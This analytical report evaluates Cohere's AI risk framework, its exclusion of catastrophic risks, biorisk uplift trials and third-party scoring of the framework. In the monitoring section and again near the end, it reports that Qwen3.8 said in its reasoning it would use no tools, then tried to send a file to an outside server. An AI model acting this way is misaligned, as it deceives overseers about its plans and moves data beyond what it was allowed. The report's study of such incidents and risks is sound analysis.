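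Cohere's answer is that customers can run their own tests again before launching a product, with Cohere's help if they ask. It writes that what counts as "acceptable" must be adapted to each customer's situation. This is a sensible division of labour, since the developer of a general model can't foresee every use. But it depends on customers running the tests, which the framework doesn't require. A small recruitment firm may not have a compliance department like a large bank's, and even the simple fairness check described earlier needed about 350 résumés from each group. Cohere partly fills the gap with its hiring test for Command A, which tests a general model on a realistic task.

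As in private deployments, Cohere leaves monitoring to customers on cloud platforms that other companies manage. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, from October 2026, gives an example of why monitoring matters. In a test in a closed environment, Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage container in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere argued that running a model on one's own servers does not by itself make it secure. Cohere was writing about a competitor's product, but customers who run Cohere's models privately need to monitor them too.

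### Developments since February 2025

Cohere promised to update the framework as its practices developed, but it does not seem to have published a second version. In 2026 Cohere still listed the framework on its legal page, and the secure AI section of its blog showed no revision. By contrast, METR lists a third version of Google DeepMind's policy and second versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

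Cohere's blog post *Building trust in AI* (10 December 2025) presents the company's approach to AI governance. Cohere's legal page lists that approach next to the framework, so the company apparently intends it to supplement the framework, not replace it.

Cohere has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The voluntary code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", so signing has little effect on how Cohere handles severe risks unless one of its models falls into that class.

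In September 2026 Aidan Gomez argued in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that AI "needs guardrails" but that a few dominant companies should not write them. He also warned that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". That trend makes insecure code a more serious risk than it was in February 2025, because outside attackers can now find the flaws more cheaply. It is consistent with the framework's view that a customer's staff are unlikely to ask for malware.

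## The case for leaving out catastrophic risks, and the objections

In the guide, Cohere wrote one sentence about catastrophic risks, calling work on AI alignment speculative and adding that "the majority of the scientific community are still critical of that space". Cohere gave reasons for leaving these risks out in the framework, fifteen months later.

The claim about scientists is hard to assess. Cohere cites no survey or paper for it and doesn't say which scientists it means. It also defines alignment as work "focused on controlling LLM outputs", which would include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, as Cohere itself does. In the framework, it describes its red teaming as a test of a model's "alignment on risk mitigation goals". Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes presumably meant research on controlling future systems much more capable than today's. But a scientist can think a field's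 methods are poor and still take the risk seriously. The paper Cohere cites in the framework takes roughly that position on biological weapons.

### The argument from evidenced risk

Cohere's argument in the framework has four steps:

1. Other developers base their frameworks on capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons or for autonomous research.
2. Studies of whether models will gain these abilities, and whether real harm would follow, are immature. They often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about, or a developed method for measuring it.
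3. A company can only assure customers about things it can measure or observe. (Cohere implies this and doesn't spell it out.)
4. Cohere therefore bases its release decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere accepts that long-term risks are worth considering and asks for better ways to assess them. Its argument is sound for certification, since a bank gains little from a supplier's assurance about biological weapons if the test behind it is unreliable. But a company can also prepare for a risk that it can't yet measure well, as other developers try to do with their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason for doing this early. Older high-risk industries learned from their accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to learn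 from the first one.

Cohere's risk table includes child sexual abuse material and malware, which it rates as unlikely but severe. A biological attack would fit the same description, so low likelihood doesn't explain why Cohere leaves out catastrophic risks. The difference must be the quality of the evidence, and Cohere relies on a single paper for that point.

### The biorisk paper

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), came out two months before the framework. It reviews the public evidence on two worries: that chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack, and that specialized biological design tools could help create more dangerous pathogens. Only the first worry concerns models like Cohere's. Three of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and the others came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mistral AI.

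They tabulated four studies of uplift from chatbots, meaning how much a chatbot adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise, and RAND, a US research organization, ran a red-team study. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own models.

| Study | Participants | Comparison with internet access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9–12 | No | Potential for uplift |
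| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

Cohere misdescribes this evidence in the framework. It writes that existing research "does not systematically compare" language models with tools such as the internet, but three of the four studies in the paper it links to made that comparison. Cohere may have meant that the comparisons were not rigorous enough, but a reader would probably conclude that nobody had made them.

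Peppin and colleagues conclude that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, but the studies were too small to establish this. RAND's 45 participants worked in teams, so there were far fewer than 45 plans to compare, and a study of that size can easily miss a real effect.

The paper also argues that information helps mostly in the early stages of a biological attack. An attacker has to get from an intention and an idea to a live organism, and then grow, test and release it. The later stages need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, which some estimates cited in the paper put within reach of only about 30,000 people worldwide. A chatbot could therefore make planning much easier and still leave the chance of a successful attack low.

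Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, reply that a tool can matter without helping with every stage. They cite a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson as showing mathematically that easing several steps raises the chance of success if biological events and attackers follow a power law (roughly, many weak groups and a few very capable ones). They judge that ESM3, a protein design model, could ease four of the seven stages in their version of the chain.

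Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attack has seven independent stages and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all seven is about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 70% at four of the stages, the total rises to about 3%, nearly four times as high. If one of the other three stages is a bottleneck with a 1% chance of success, the same tool still nearly quadruples the total, but only from about 0.016% to 0.06%. Both sides can therefore be right, one about the relative increase and the other about the absolute level. Whether the increase matters depends on how hard the bottleneck is, how many people try, and how much damage a success would do.

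Qureshi and colleagues overstate the position of Peppin and colleagues, who ask for research on the entire chain but don't claim that a tool has to affect all of it to be dangerous. Peppin and colleagues also warn that reading their paper as a dismissal of the risk "would be irresponsible", and they call for continual assessment of new generations of models. Cohere took the paper's criticism of the evidence but left out its advice to keep assessing new models.

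### Uplift trials in 2025 and 2026

The studies in the biorisk paper are out of date, since they tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Later trials have addressed some of Cohere's criticisms of the methods, with mixed results.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical laboratory work rather than access to information. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped lab and set them tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people who could use only the internet completed the core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

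This result supports Cohere up to a point, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one. The people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the team estimated that the AI group's success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the internet group. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or may have helped a good deal.

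It also matters why the participants failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations for SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so missing skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that such advice had become more accurate by 2026. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 result may not hold for newer models.

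*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, goes further. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational lab skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, since 71 of the 76 participants who had only the internet failed to complete the core tasks, even in a lab already equipped for them.

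AI has made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. That comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with 57 novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on several technical tasks, including laboratory automation.

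Some developers have acted on evidence of this kind before it matured. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier trials for having as few as eight to ten participants. Such evidence would be too weak to use under Cohere's standard.

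In a much larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only public tools. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were made with the model. The researchers had decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

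Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and it no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate how well they would work. Even so, Gupta and colleagues did most of what Cohere said was missing from this research. They compared the model with the internet, covered several stages of an attack, and used the result to decide on safeguards.

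Trials can also be too weak to support a reassuring answer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test of whether the company's new model was better than Kimi K3, a rival model, at helping novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and had a significant outlier. A study with those problems can't rule out material help.

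### SaferAI's assessment

Stelling and colleagues wrote their paper for SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic came first with 34%. They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 on each criterion. This report uses a 2026 revision of the paper, which gives this "peer ceiling" as 51% in the abstract and 54% in the results.

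They did praise Cohere for "an unusually clear risk prioritization process", because it rates harms by likelihood and severity and explains how it decides which to focus on. Cohere scored 75% on that criterion, but the criterion has so little weight that this added less than half a percentage point to its total.

The main objection is that Cohere excludes weapons and autonomous research as speculative without explaining how it reached that decision or what would change it. This criticism is fair, because if Cohere excludes a risk on the grounds that the evidence is immature, it should be able to describe what evidence would be mature enough. Cohere was still more open than many of its peers, most of which don't explain why they left out particular risks.

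Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark "aspirational" and scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so Cohere's 8% doesn't mean that its safety work is 8% as good as it should be. Cohere got no credit, for example, for the safety tests it published in its Command A report. A company that made detailed promises and broke them could outscore one with strong practices and a short document. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

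The scoring is also partly circular, because many of the criteria concern thresholds and the safeguards tied to them, and a company that rejects this approach is bound to score badly on those. That doesn't explain Cohere's 7% for governance, which covers measures such as board oversight, internal audit and protection for staff who raise concerns. A company could adopt all of these even if it were concerned only with risks such as bias in résumé summaries.

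### Whether the framework meets the Seoul commitments

It is doubtful whether the framework meets Cohere's Seoul commitments on severe risks, thresholds and what to do when a model reaches one. It partly addresses severe risks because it covers child sexual abuse material and malware, and most people would call the worst cases of either severe.

The only threshold in the framework is the rule against releasing a model with significant regressions. Cohere doesn't connect this rule to a level of harm it would find intolerable, give an example of a situation that would reach that level, or say that it would ever abandon a model.

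The rule is also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. A model becomes more useful to an attacker as it gets better at biology or programming, and Cohere's final evaluation would count that change as an improvement, if it detected it at all. A model could pass every comparison with its predecessor and still be the first that could give a novice serious help with a weapon.

On an ordinary reading, Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework but not its promises about thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one. The framework also describes no test for biological risks, although Cohere promised the White House such tests in 2023.

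### What is observable in late 2026

Because Cohere's standard refers to "today", the risks it covers should change over time. Some of the risks Cohere set aside in February 2025 now seem to qualify. Its examples of catastrophic risks included radiological weapons, and Amazon has since measured material uplift in planning radiological attacks.

Developers have also reported worrying use by real customers. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biological research, according to *Anthropic report*, a newsletter article by the physician Céline Gounder (2026). The cases show that a company can sometimes observe possible misuse when it can see how people use its model, though they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. In a private deployment, Cohere would learn of a similar case only if the customer noticed and reported it.

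Cohere has published its own observation of unwanted autonomous action, from a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file to Beijing. The test makes such action harder to treat as purely speculative, though the incident was far from a catastrophe and the framework already lists "excessive agency" among the risks of deployment.

None of this shows that Cohere's models are dangerous. The main trials tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, and even those models produced mixed results. A weaker model might not help a novice, and bank employees using it are unlikely to seek that kind of help. Full trials are also expensive. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to recruit 527 participants and needed dozens of experts to grade their plans. A company of Cohere's size could reasonably decide that such a trial was out of proportion to the risk.

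Cohere could start with a much easier step, such as publishing its models' scores on an existing test of practical virology. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one such test. If Cohere's models scored far below the models that have raised concern, the company would have some evidence for leaving biological weapons out. It could also name the score at which it would reconsider, which would answer SaferAI's objection.
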